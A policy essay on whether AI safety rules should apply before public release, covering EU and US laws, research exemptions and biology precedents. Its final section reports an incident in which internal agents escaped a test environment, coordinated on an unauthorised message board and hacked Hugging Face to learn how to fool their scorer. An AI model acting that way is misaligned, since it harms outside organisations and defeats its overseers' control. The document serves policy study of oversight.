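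"Extensive" internal use does badly on every test because no number defines it. Kwon and Casper discuss one remedy, a threshold for inference compute, the computation a model uses while it works. A company could measure that and know the day it crossed the threshold. But a company-wide assistant that answers questions about travel expenses might use more computation than a small group of agents designing the next model. Kwon and Casper describe the general trade-off. A law can instead apply based on whether the company relies on the model for consequential work, or whether the model can reach sensitive infrastructure. These criteria follow the risk more closely, but the regulator has to take the company's word on whether they are met.

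### Releases without a clear first day

A regulator can easily see and prove a public release, but restricted releases are harder. Anthropic announced its limited preview of Mythos Preview, but a company could offer a similar preview under confidentiality agreements, and the regulator might not learn of it for months. It could still establish the date afterwards, because each customer has a contract and its own records. Internal use usually leaves no such evidence outside the company.

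SB 53's exception for outsiders who mainly evaluate a model gives developers a way around the release trigger. A developer could call fifty companies "evaluation partners" and let them use the model in their daily business. To prove a release, California would have to show what the partners mainly did with the model. Internal use is hard to police because of the same dispute over testing and real use, although outside partners have less reason to protect the developer.

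A company can also sell a model's output without releasing the model. It might use the model to design drugs or write software for clients, who pay for the work but have no access to the model.

It can also be hard to tell whether a change after release triggers a new duty. California requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but each developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 changed the product, but arguably not the model.

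A legislature could remove some of this uncertainty by counting access by anyone outside the company, except a narrow list of testers, as release. It could also require developers to keep a register of outside organisations and the date each got access. This would take little extra work, since companies already need the information to run their accounts.

### Three gaps in the rules on internal use

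In a study published in January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared the EU Act and its Code of Practice, the California and New York laws, and the federal bill discussed earlier. They found three gaps in how these rules treat internal use.

One problem is unclear scope, as in the disputes over Recital 97 and the word "extensively." Kwon and Casper add that the Code of Practice lets companies define their own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable. A company cannot use this freedom to escape the Act, but it could classify its own offices as a low-risk setting and apply weaker safeguards there.

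The rules are also written as if a model stays much the same between assessments. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a system in January, then changes it daily throughout February with further training and new tools. By March the system may be much more capable. If each change counts as minor under the company's own criteria, the company has nothing new to disclose until the next quarterly summary. One model can also become several as teams adapt copies for their own purposes. Released models change too, but customers want stable versions and complain when a product behaves differently.

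The EU's Code handles this better than the state laws. It requires a company to update its report when there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that changes, such as access to additional tools, have materially undermined its earlier case for safety. However, the company itself still decides whether those grounds exist.

The third gap is that regulators know much less than developers. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs facts about a model to show that the law covers it, but cannot demand those facts until it has shown this. Under the federal bill, for example, officials would first have to know which company to ask for its code and weights.

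This problem is smaller for the leading companies than the study implies. Very few developers can train frontier models, and any regulator could name most of them, though not their unreleased models. A duty to list every model above a certain size that employees can use would reveal many of these models, and the regulator could then ask about each one.

The study is also an analysis of legal texts, written seven months before the EU could enforce its rules on general-purpose models. It shows what companies may be able to withhold but offers little evidence of whether they do.

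### Notice based on computing power

The EU Act already partly addresses this by requiring a provider to tell the Commission when a general-purpose model meets the compute threshold. The provider has two weeks from when the model meets it or from when "it becomes known that these requirements will be met", in the wording reproduced in Algolia's *AI Act*. According to Recital 112, providers can know this before training ends because they allocate computing power in advance, so on a natural reading the notice could be due before the model exists.

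If the company doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as having systemic risk once it finds out, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The European Commission's *Article 52* also requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

The weak point is again the exclusion for research and development in the definition of a general-purpose model. A developer could argue that a model in training is not yet a general-purpose model, so there is nothing to notify. That reading would give the words "will be met" very little effect, so the argument looks weak for a model on its way to market. It is stronger for a model that the company never intends to sell.

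The 2023 US executive order imposed reporting duties that did not depend on market release. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Companies had to report their training runs, how they protected the model weights, and what their safety tests found. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover runs planned for the next six months. The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order four months later.

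A government can write a reporting duty with no reference to release, as the order did. But such a duty is fragile when it depends on one president's signature, and the order was revoked. Because the full system never began, we can't learn much from the order about how well the reporting would have worked.

This kind of notice is also meant only to inform the regulator that a model exists or soon will. It doesn't cover when employees start using the model or what they use it for.

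### Summaries, whistleblowers and inspection

If internal use has no clear first day, a law can require reports on a regular schedule, as California does with its quarterly summaries. The regulator then only has to prove that a summary is missing or false, not when use began.

A regulator would have difficulty proving that a summary is false, because California and New York ask for summaries but not the test results behind them. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the state's bill set no particular standards for what developers disclose about their risk management. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

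Employees are best placed to prove internal use because they know which model they used and when. According to Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, SB 53 protects any employee who reports that the company has broken the law or made false statements about its management of catastrophic risk. Only employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents are protected for reporting the risk itself. An engineer with no safety role who sees a model evading its controls may therefore have to show that the company lied or broke the law to be protected. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

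Ganz and Koch say legislators also cut protection for outside evaluators, whom confidentiality agreements can silence. They cite a survey in which every respondent from a frontier lab had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. Koch founded the organisation that ran the survey, and people who answer a whistleblowing group's questions may be unusually worried. Still, a reporting channel is of little use if staff expect nobody competent to handle their reports. The EU has opened a channel too. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool for people who work with AI providers and a separate channel for companies that build on those providers' models.

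Inspectors can also observe a company's work directly. Kwon and Casper point out that the US nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants, and that drug companies give the Food and Drug Administration their trial plans before testing begins. Both agencies see the work long before a product reaches customers. The comparison is limited because a reactor is a fixed object with a licence, and a drug trial has a written plan and a first patient. But an inspector who is regularly inside a company, or an outside evaluator embedded there, doesn't need to identify the exact day use began.

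The main constraint may be staff. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, expects agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems. He prefers independent testing bodies but warns against repeating the mistake of credit rating agencies, which banks paid to rate the banks' own securities. Lorica is cautious about new regulation and doubts that anyone can define recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI, clearly enough to ban it. Yet he supports requiring companies to watch for unauthorised activity by AI agents and to report serious incidents involving internal models, because he thinks such rules are easier to enforce. His support is evidence against the claim that duties are practical only when tied to release.

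Regulators could not safely rely on companies' own monitoring alone. In October 2026, outside testers from METR and Redwood Research reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents.

### What regulators have received and enforced

In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) examine SB 53 a year after it passed. They see the law as a way to produce evidence, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the state checks their claims. They call it a critical first step, but much of the system for checking those claims still has to be built. California needs a stronger system for evaluating models, and it has to make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. They expect early choices, such as how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident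 reports, to shape the law for years.

The public cannot yet judge how well the reporting works. ObjectSecurity, a cybersecurity company, says that from 2027 the state must publish yearly anonymised summaries of critical incidents and whistleblower reports. That description doesn't include the confidential summaries on internal use, so the public may not see how the part of the law most relevant here is working.

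The first major test of SB 53's reporting rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. A law can therefore cover internal use and still miss an incident that made news around the world.

California's attorney general still opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November the state sued, arguing that the company's lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The state didn't need a model release to act, but it did need an attack on another company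 that became public. A model that quietly speeds up research inside its developer gives investigators no similar event to start from.

OpenAI asked for wider rules in August, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents, such as break-ins, during training and evaluation. One expert told him the costs could also hold back competitors. OpenAI's motives may be mixed, but a developer that proposes such a duty presumably thinks it can comply.

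On November 18, California published recommendations that go further. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they include independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, broader incident reporting, and the power to order a shutdown in an emergency. The recommendations are not yet law, but the governor has signed two related bills, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a register of AI auditors.

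The EU had less time to build a record. Until August 2, 2026, its AI Office could only engage informally with companies that make general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The EU AI Act Newsletter described technical discussions with companies as the office's main tool, with formal powers for cases where discussion isn't enough. Those powers include demanding documents and ordering changes. The Next Web reported in July that the unit responsible had 36 people.

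The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The reports published since then describe requests and an investigation, but no fine or recall.

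Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The office's requests to leading developers cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, which concerns what happens inside the company.

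Even here, the regulator was reacting to events. Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post. According to Bastians and Herbosch, OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the hack, so the complaint may be about who heard first. Either way, the office learned about an internal model because OpenAI chose to disclose the incident.

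It is also unclear whether the EU's questions can lead to penalties. Constantin cites lawyers who say the Act does not apply to testing because of its research exemption. If they are right, the Commission could have good evidence of what happened during an evaluation but no legal duty that it could enforce.

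## Writing an exemption that protects research

The lawyers who doubt that the EU can penalise companies for what their models did during testing rely on the AI Act's research exemption. Legislators write such exemptions because AI research involves so many experiments. A team might train thirty small models in a week to compare ways of ordering the training data. If every run triggered a legal duty, the paperwork could take longer than the experiments.

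### The case for leaving development alone

Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, argue that developers and regulators learn about a technology's benefits and harms largely by experimenting. Because nobody knows in advance which experiments will matter, a rule that stops them early may also prevent the discovery of solutions to those harms. For example, they see growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to interpret and to align with users' intentions, so limiting model size for safety reasons could make safety harder to achieve. They would restrict developers in advance only to prevent "specific, foreseeable, and preventable harms".

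The AI researcher and entrepreneur Jeremy Howard opposed California's SB 1047 on more practical grounds. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), he predicted that researchers would avoid promising work for fear of triggering the bill by accident, and that the cost of fees, audits and lawyers would deter small firms. He also thought it unreasonable to blame the creator of a general-purpose model for misuse, which the creator can no more prevent than the maker of a web browser can.

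*Blenders Versus Bombs* uses the example of electric motors to argue that the law should regulate applications, because safety depends on the application. A law that made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use might stop some people from building guided bombs, but it would also deprive us of blenders and dialysis machines. John deVadoss draws the same conclusion in his IEEE Spectrum article, "Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use".

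Perault is more concerned with competition. A large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance, while a startup already struggles to pay for chips and skilled staff. He also argues that rules on development do little for consumers. Fraud is a crime whether or not the criminal uses AI, so he would rather train prosecutors to handle fraud cases that involve AI.

Perault's employer, a16z, gains if the companies it has invested in spend less on compliance. That interest is a reason to check his argument but doesn't make the argument wrong. Neither Perault nor Howard gives figures for compliance costs. The governor vetoed SB 1047, so nobody could test Howard's predictions.

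The argument about small firms is sound, but it supports a size threshold much more than it supports starting duties at release. A startup usually has to release something soon to earn money, while a large company can afford to use a model in-house for months. A heavy duty that begins at release could therefore hurt the startup more than a duty on how the largest developers use their own models would.

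Regulating only use also burdens small businesses. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* discusses the objection that rules based on use sound friendlier to the market but often end up much broader. The Texas bill HB 1709, for example, included duties for ordinary businesses that use AI. A rule on frontier models would affect only a few developers.

The uses are also hard to list. One witness told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that nobody can count all the applications of a tool like ChatGPT. He called regulating them one by one a losing game of whac-a-mole, at least for the more extreme risks.

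### Does history favour rules on use?

Perault cites hammers, internet protocols and computers, and concludes that governments have long regulated how people use technology rather than how companies make it. The internet examples are good, since nobody needed a licence to write an email program.

But a maker can build all of these tools without endangering anyone else. Governments tend to step in earlier when an accident or theft could do serious harm before a sale. An American company needs a licence to build a nuclear reactor, and a laboratory has to register with the government before it works with anthrax. Aviation regulators also certify an airliner's design and the factory that makes it well before any passenger boards. The claim is therefore wrong as general history, and whether frontier AI belongs with these cases depends on how much harm an unreleased model can do.

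Nuclear power also offers some of the best evidence for Perault's underlying worry. Bryan and Teodoridis write that researchers in the 1950s were working on dozens of reactor types that differed widely in safety and efficiency. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules came to favour those designs. Light water reactors then dominated the world market, although even at the time experts did not consider them the most promising design for efficiency or safety. Engineers are only now returning to alternatives such as molten salt reactors.

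Regulation was probably not the only cause, because the US Navy had already chosen light water reactors for its submarines. The example also involves a regulator whose approval was required. Such a regulator can keep a technology from changing by approving only familiar designs, but one that only asks companies to report what they are building has much less power to do so.

### Research rules in biology and medicine

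Three American examples show how governments have regulated research before there was any product to sell.

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some of them worried about what they might create and called for a voluntary moratorium on such experiments until an international conference could assess the risks. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the conference agreed that scientists should build containment into the design of each experiment and match the strength of the containment to the estimated risk as closely as possible.

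The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, issued guidelines in 1976. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that institutions with NIH funding had to set up committees to oversee these experiments. NIH policy requires each committee to have at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution who represent the local community. The committees could therefore make most decisions locally.

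The first version of the NIH guidelines was strict. *Tinkering with genes and embryos* reports that scientists tended to stop publicly discussing ideas for future research because genetic engineering was so politically difficult. A count of delayed experiments would not include this harm. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, after the feared accidents had not happened, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most ordinary experiments from special review. In 1982, American regulators approved insulin made by engineered bacteria.

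So a government can regulate research early, loosen the rules as evidence comes in, and still have a successful industry. The example can't show how much faster the field would have moved without the NIH's guidelines. And the NIH could enforce them by threatening to withhold grants, which would not worry a frontier AI company much.

*Trust in Science* points out that research and use are hard to separate in recombinant DNA work, because the experiments themselves use microbes that can escape and multiply. An AI agent that breaks out of a test environment raises a similar problem, but AI developers have much less experience with containment than biologists, who have had decades to learn which barriers hold.

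The American rules on dangerous pathogens are a closer parallel to a release trigger. *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) traces them to 1995, when a man with ties to white supremacists used a forged letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria by post. No law barred him from having them, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. The first rules, which took effect in 1997, required laboratories to register if they sent or received pathogens on an official list, but not if they only kept their own stock.

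In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores, which infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked for a list of every laboratory that had the bacterium. The rules at the time applied only when the material changed hands, so officials knew only about laboratories that had transferred or received it since April 1997, and the list was probably incomplete. Congress then extended the rules to possession and use.

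The stricter rules may have made research considerably more expensive. M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2010) compared how many papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus scientists published per million dollars of American research funding before and after the new laws. They did the same for an organism the rules did not cover. Morse reports their figures, which imply an increase in the cost per paper.

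| Subject of the research | Papers per $1 million before | Papers per $1 million after | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| Unregulated comparison | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* summarises this as a two- to fivefold rise in cost, and says the laws also restricted international collaboration. But papers on the unregulated organism also became more expensive. If the cost of papers on the regulated pathogens would have risen as much anyway, the additional increase was about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

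Even these lower figures may overstate the effect of the rules, and Morse warns that the rules alone do not explain the fall in papers per dollar. Funding for biodefence surged after the attacks, and new money often pays for buildings and training long before it produces papers. The number of papers and researchers also grew in both fields.

The study shows that rules on research can be expensive, but its figures don't transfer to AI. The pathogen rules applied to any laboratory, however small, that had a listed organism, and by the end of 2012 they covered more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people. A rule for frontier developers would cover a handful of very rich companies.

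Drug trials offer a third approach. Before an American company first tests a new drug on people, it sends the Food and Drug Administration its animal results, manufacturing details and trial plan. The company can start the trial 30 days later unless the agency puts it on hold. Chemists don't need this permission to invent the compound, and the company needs separate approval to sell it. Regulators therefore leave most early research alone but step in years before the drug reaches the market.

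Supporters of a release trigger could say that this duty, too, begins only when somebody outside the laboratory faces a risk. Critics could answer that an AI model may put outsiders at risk while it is still inside the company. The drug rule also assumes a fixed product and a slow timetable. A compound stays the same during a trial, but Anthropic kept training Claude Mythos Preview while its employees used it, and gave partners access after six weeks. A 30-day wait would have taken most of that time.

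### When the research is what worries people

At a frontier AI company, using a model to build its successor is research, and it is also the activity that critics of release triggers most want the law to cover. Biologists can usually distinguish their research from what makes it dangerous. They can study a virus inside a sealed laboratory, and the virus doesn't help them design the next one.

Pistillo mentions AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in 2025 and built on its Gemini models. According to Google, AlphaEvolve made its data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models underlying AlphaEvolve itself. A scientist could reasonably call this computer science research, a shareholder could call it product development, and somebody worried about an intelligence explosion could call it an early version of one. All three would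 be right, so an exemption for "research" would have to specify whether it covers work like this.

Howard proposes a different line in a longer essay, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024). He uses "release" to mean only giving others a model's weights and code, and "deployment" to mean running a system that uses the model. Since weights can do nothing until someone builds them into a system, he would regulate deployment but not training or release.

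Howard is one of the best-known critics of rules on development, yet he sees no safety reason to treat internal and external deployment differently. He also accepts that a company can deploy a model during training, such as by connecting it to outside systems in a test. By his definition, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation were deployed, although no customer had access to the most important one. His position protects researchers and small firms without tying duties to market release.

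The research exemption has a gap, because a thief can steal weights that nobody has deployed. SB 53 addresses this with a separate rule on the security of unreleased weights.

### Three cases

Lawmakers can base a research exemption on purpose, institution, computing power or revenue. Three imaginary developers show how these work.

The first is a university laboratory in Boston that trains small models to behave deceptively and studies how to detect that deception. It has 100 Nvidia A100 chips. If they ran at full speed all year, they would perform about 10²⁴ operations, or 1% of the 10²⁶ threshold.

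The second is a startup with ten employees that sells a tool for reviewing contracts. It starts from an open model (one whose weights anyone can download) that another company trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The startup then fine-tunes it, or trains it a little further for a particular task. Howard describes a model called Dolphin, whose makers fine-tuned a Chinese model in about 0.03% of the original training time. The same share here would be 6 × 10²² operations, or about ten weeks on 30 A100 GPUs.

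The third is a frontier company with $20 billion in annual revenue. Thousands of copies of its unreleased model write code and run experiments for the next model, with little human help.

An exemption based on purpose, such as one for scientific research, would cover the university, although the university might need a lawyer to be sure, especially if a company paid for the work. The exemption would do little for the startup, because the startup is developing a product. The startup would need an exemption for all development before release, and that would protect the frontier company too.

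The EU's "sole purpose" test for scientific research seems to exclude the frontier company's general-purpose model, but Pistillo identifies a possible way around it. Because the text refers to systems "or" models, the company might put the model inside a system it built only for research and argue that the system qualifies. Pistillo leaves open whether this argument would succeed. He also raises the possibility that "scientific research" does not include research on AI at all, in which case even the university laboratory could lose its protection.

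New York bases its exemption on the type of **institution**. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not apply to accredited colleges and universities "in New York State" when they do academic research on AI models, or to Empire AI, a public research consortium. The laboratory in Boston would not qualify, nor would the startup or an independent non-profit doing exactly the same work. The frontier company would remain covered by the law.

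An exemption for universities is easy to apply, but companies and universities often work together. A company could pay a university to train a frontier model and then buy the rights, and the university would be exempt during training. New York partly deals with this by requiring large developers to renew their disclosure statement when ownership of a model changes, but in this case the change would come after training.

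Some academic opposition continued despite the exemption. Field (2025) reports in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* that a group of technology companies and academic institutions spent an estimated $17,000 to $25,000 on advertisements against the bill. Cameron Miller, a management professor, argued in *AI research and investment face regulatory headwinds if RAISE Act becomes law* that New York should support partnerships between universities and industry and protect open-source research. An exemption that covers only the university does not help with either, because its industrial partner still has to comply.

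**Computing power.** A threshold of 10²⁶ operations excludes the university laboratory by a wide margin. Even if the laboratory's computing power grew fourfold a year, as that of the largest training runs has, it would take more than three years to reach the threshold. The frontier company is well above it.

SB 53's wording leaves some doubt about whether the startup is a frontier developer. In AGORA's copy of the law, the computing power behind a model includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning that the developer applies to an earlier model. An unfriendly reader could add the other company's 2 × 10²⁶ operations to the startup's and call the startup a frontier developer. The better reading is that it isn't one, because the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that person "has used, or intends to use". Legislators could remove the doubt by stating that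 a developer counts only its own computing.

If the unfriendly reading won, the startup would still owe only a smaller developer's duties, a short transparency report and reports of critical incidents.

Dolphin also shows that a computing threshold can miss changes in a model's behavior. The original Chinese model called Taiwan an inseparable part of China, while Dolphin called it a sovereign state. Howard argues that a few hours of fine-tuning on one modest computer can completely change how a model behaves. The startup could therefore remove a model's safeguards using almost no computing power.

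The frontier company might also avoid the threshold by training a smaller model just for AI research. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major AI regulation assumes developers improve models mainly through ever larger pre-training runs, and that events have undermined this assumption. SB 53 partly addresses this criticism by counting the computation used for fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, but it does not count the computation a model uses while it works.

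A revenue threshold of $500 million protects the startup unless a large company controls it, since California counts affiliates' revenue too. Used alone, the threshold would fail to protect many universities, because a large research university can take in several billion dollars a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. California avoids this problem only because its definition of a large developer also requires exceeding the computing threshold.

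California's revenue test covers the frontier company but not a rich laboratory with no sales. An earlier draft of New York's bill, on the New York State Senate's website, instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, whatever their revenue. Legislators later replaced that test with California's. The spending test was better for covering such laboratories, because a developer cannot train many frontier models without spending the money.

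California's legislators knew that their thresholds might need to change. SB 53 states that models from smaller companies may pose a catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need more legislation. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that they are covered.

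SB 1047 contained another option, an exemption based on a model's abilities. Asterisk's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* explains that developers could have skipped most safety requirements for models similar to ones already known to be safe. The startup could use this exemption as long as its fine-tuning had not added a dangerous ability, but the frontier company could not use it for its newest model.

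The table shows what each exemption would do on its own.

| Basis of the exemption | University laboratory | Startup | Frontier company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific purpose | Exempt, if the law counts AI research as science | Duty applies | Unclear if it builds a system only for research |
| Institution, as in New York | Duty applies, because it is in Boston | Duty applies | Duty applies, except to work that a university does for it |
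| Less than 10²⁶ operations | Exempt | Exempt if only its own computing counts | Duty applies, unless it uses a smaller research model |
| Less than $500 million in revenue | Duty applies if the university is large | Exempt, unless a large company controls it | Duty applies |
| Known safe abilities | Exempt if its models resemble safe ones | Exempt if fine-tuning adds no danger | Duty applies to its newest model |
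| Computing power and revenue together, as in SB 53 | Exempt | Exempt | Duty applies |

Only the combination handles all three cases correctly. Replacing revenue with spending would also cover the rich laboratory with no sales. Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and cover large developers as companies, whatever models they have. They point out that American regulators often regulate companies this way in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly.

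### Exempting the model under study

Size thresholds protect universities and startups, but not researchers at frontier companies. Those researchers also run thousands of small experiments, including many on safety, and have as much reason as academics to avoid paperwork.

A drafter could distinguish between models that researchers study and models that do research. A small model that a company trains to deceive and then examines is the first kind, while an unreleased model that writes the code for its successor is the second. An exemption could cover the first kind and exclude the second, whatever the purpose of the work.

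For a large developer, the clause might exempt training or testing a model in an environment where it cannot reach outside systems. Duties would begin when the developer lets an unreleased model change the code, data or computers the company uses to develop other models.

This follows the principle biologists adopted in the 1970s that precautions should match the risk of the experiment. The "controlled conditions" in the EU's chemicals regulation work similarly. According to Pistillo, the laboratory must have measures to limit people's exposure to the substance. A regulator can inspect such measures more easily than a researcher's intentions.

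The distinction between studying a model and using it no longer works when a company does both at once, as Anthropic did when employees worked with Mythos Preview while the company was still studying and training it. The duties should apply in such cases, because the company's systems face the same risk whether or not the model is also being studied. Otherwise a developer could avoid every duty by recording its agents' work and calling the recordings a study.

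A containment test also depends on the containment working. OpenAI might well have claimed the exemption the day before its models attacked Hugging Face. The exemption would therefore have to end as soon as a model gets out, and developers would have to keep logs showing when that happened.

Safety researchers may have the best remaining objection. They increasingly want to use AI agents to find faults in other models, and under this clause an unreleased agent that edited the company's code for that purpose would trigger the duties. A short notice and a risk assessment for each new agent would cause little delay, but a month's wait or a government permit could slow safety research at the largest companies, along with their other work.

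## Judging how much harm can happen before release

Whether a short notice or a month's wait is justified depends on how much harm a model can do before outsiders have access to it. Supporters of a release trigger expect very little. Until the summer of 2026, they could also point out that critics could cite hardly any documented cases of an unreleased model hurting someone outside the company that built it.

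### The case that the harm is speculative

Far fewer people use an unreleased model than a released one, and the company hired all of them and can dismiss them. Suppose a model makes a harmful mistake once in every million conversations. If 2,000 employees each have 20 conversations a day, the mistake will occur about once every 25 days. After release, with 100 million conversations a day, it will occur about 100 times a day. Most of the harms AI has caused so far also required someone to use it. For example, a fraudster had to send the cloned voice message, and an employer had to use the discriminatory hiring tool.

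Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI affects society mainly through adoption, so a laboratory breakthrough changes little by itself. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful applications and from people's adoption of those applications, which can take decades. They call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether it is above zero, and they put catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) in that category. They also expect companies to catch many cases of misalignment early, because a system has to perform well at minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones.

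A 2024 newsletter article, From the New World's *Contra Kitchen Sink AI Regulation*, applies similar reasoning to a US policy proposal. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, had recommended holding companies accountable at every stage of an AI system's life. The article traces nearly all the harms in the NTIA's report either to training data, as with copyright infringement, or to the product that consumers use. It finds no argument in the report that intervening between initial training and release would reduce any of these harms.

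That is a fair criticism of the NTIA, but it only shows that one agency hadn't made the argument. The article is mainly about startups that adapt other companies' models and doesn't discuss what frontier developers do with their own. It also acknowledges one possible exception among the harms, "obstacles to reliable control by humans", which became important in 2026.

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, uses a test called marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds little risk if library books explain it too. For internal use, the natural comparison is with what employees or hackers could already do with released models. If the unreleased model is only slightly better, its marginal risk looks small. But the report also accepts evidence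 from simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries, so its approach doesn't require lawmakers to wait until a model has injured someone.

### Harm that needs no customers

METR acknowledged in its January 2025 analysis that testing before sale works well for most products, because crash tests and drug trials mainly protect the people who will use the product. A powerful model can also endanger people who never use it, and METR describes dangers that can begin before release. Thieves can steal the weights as soon as they exist, employees can misuse the model once they have access, and a model with unintended goals can cause harm even during training. A test just before release may come months too late to prevent these harms.

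A company can end the risks from employees or customers using a model by cutting off their access, but someone could still steal the weights from its computers. METR therefore wants developers to secure their weights before they build more powerful models. At a minimum, it wants them to test for dangerous abilities before many employees start using a model.

METR still considers pre-release tests necessary because they can prevent many harms by customers, but it thinks the field relies on them too much, as its own earlier work did. In 2025, it described what could happen but gave no example of an unreleased model that had harmed an outsider, so "speculative" was a reasonable description at the time.

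The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which about 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this kind of problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on weak evidence may make useless or unnecessary rules, but waiting for strong evidence may leave them unprepared for a fast-growing risk.

The dilemma is worse before release, when the developer holds almost all the evidence. If a legislature waits for evidence about internal models but doesn't require companies to report any, it may never learn whether the risk is real. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept much of this, since they want governments to gather evidence and support transparency requirements for developers. Their argument is much stronger against burdensome restrictions than against a duty to report.

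### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had tried to isolate the test environment from the internet, and it switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. They ran their own code on 41 of the server workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

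Hugging Face says the agents accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents also used a customer's account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name, and took over a user's application on Modal, a cloud service. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

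Two models took part. The one that did most of the damage was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that only a few of its staff used. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, though in these tests it ran with fewer safeguards than customers get.

OpenAI let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could fool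 it. They joined even though they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, mostly examining the events of a single week, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they published. But OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and did not pay them. They say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

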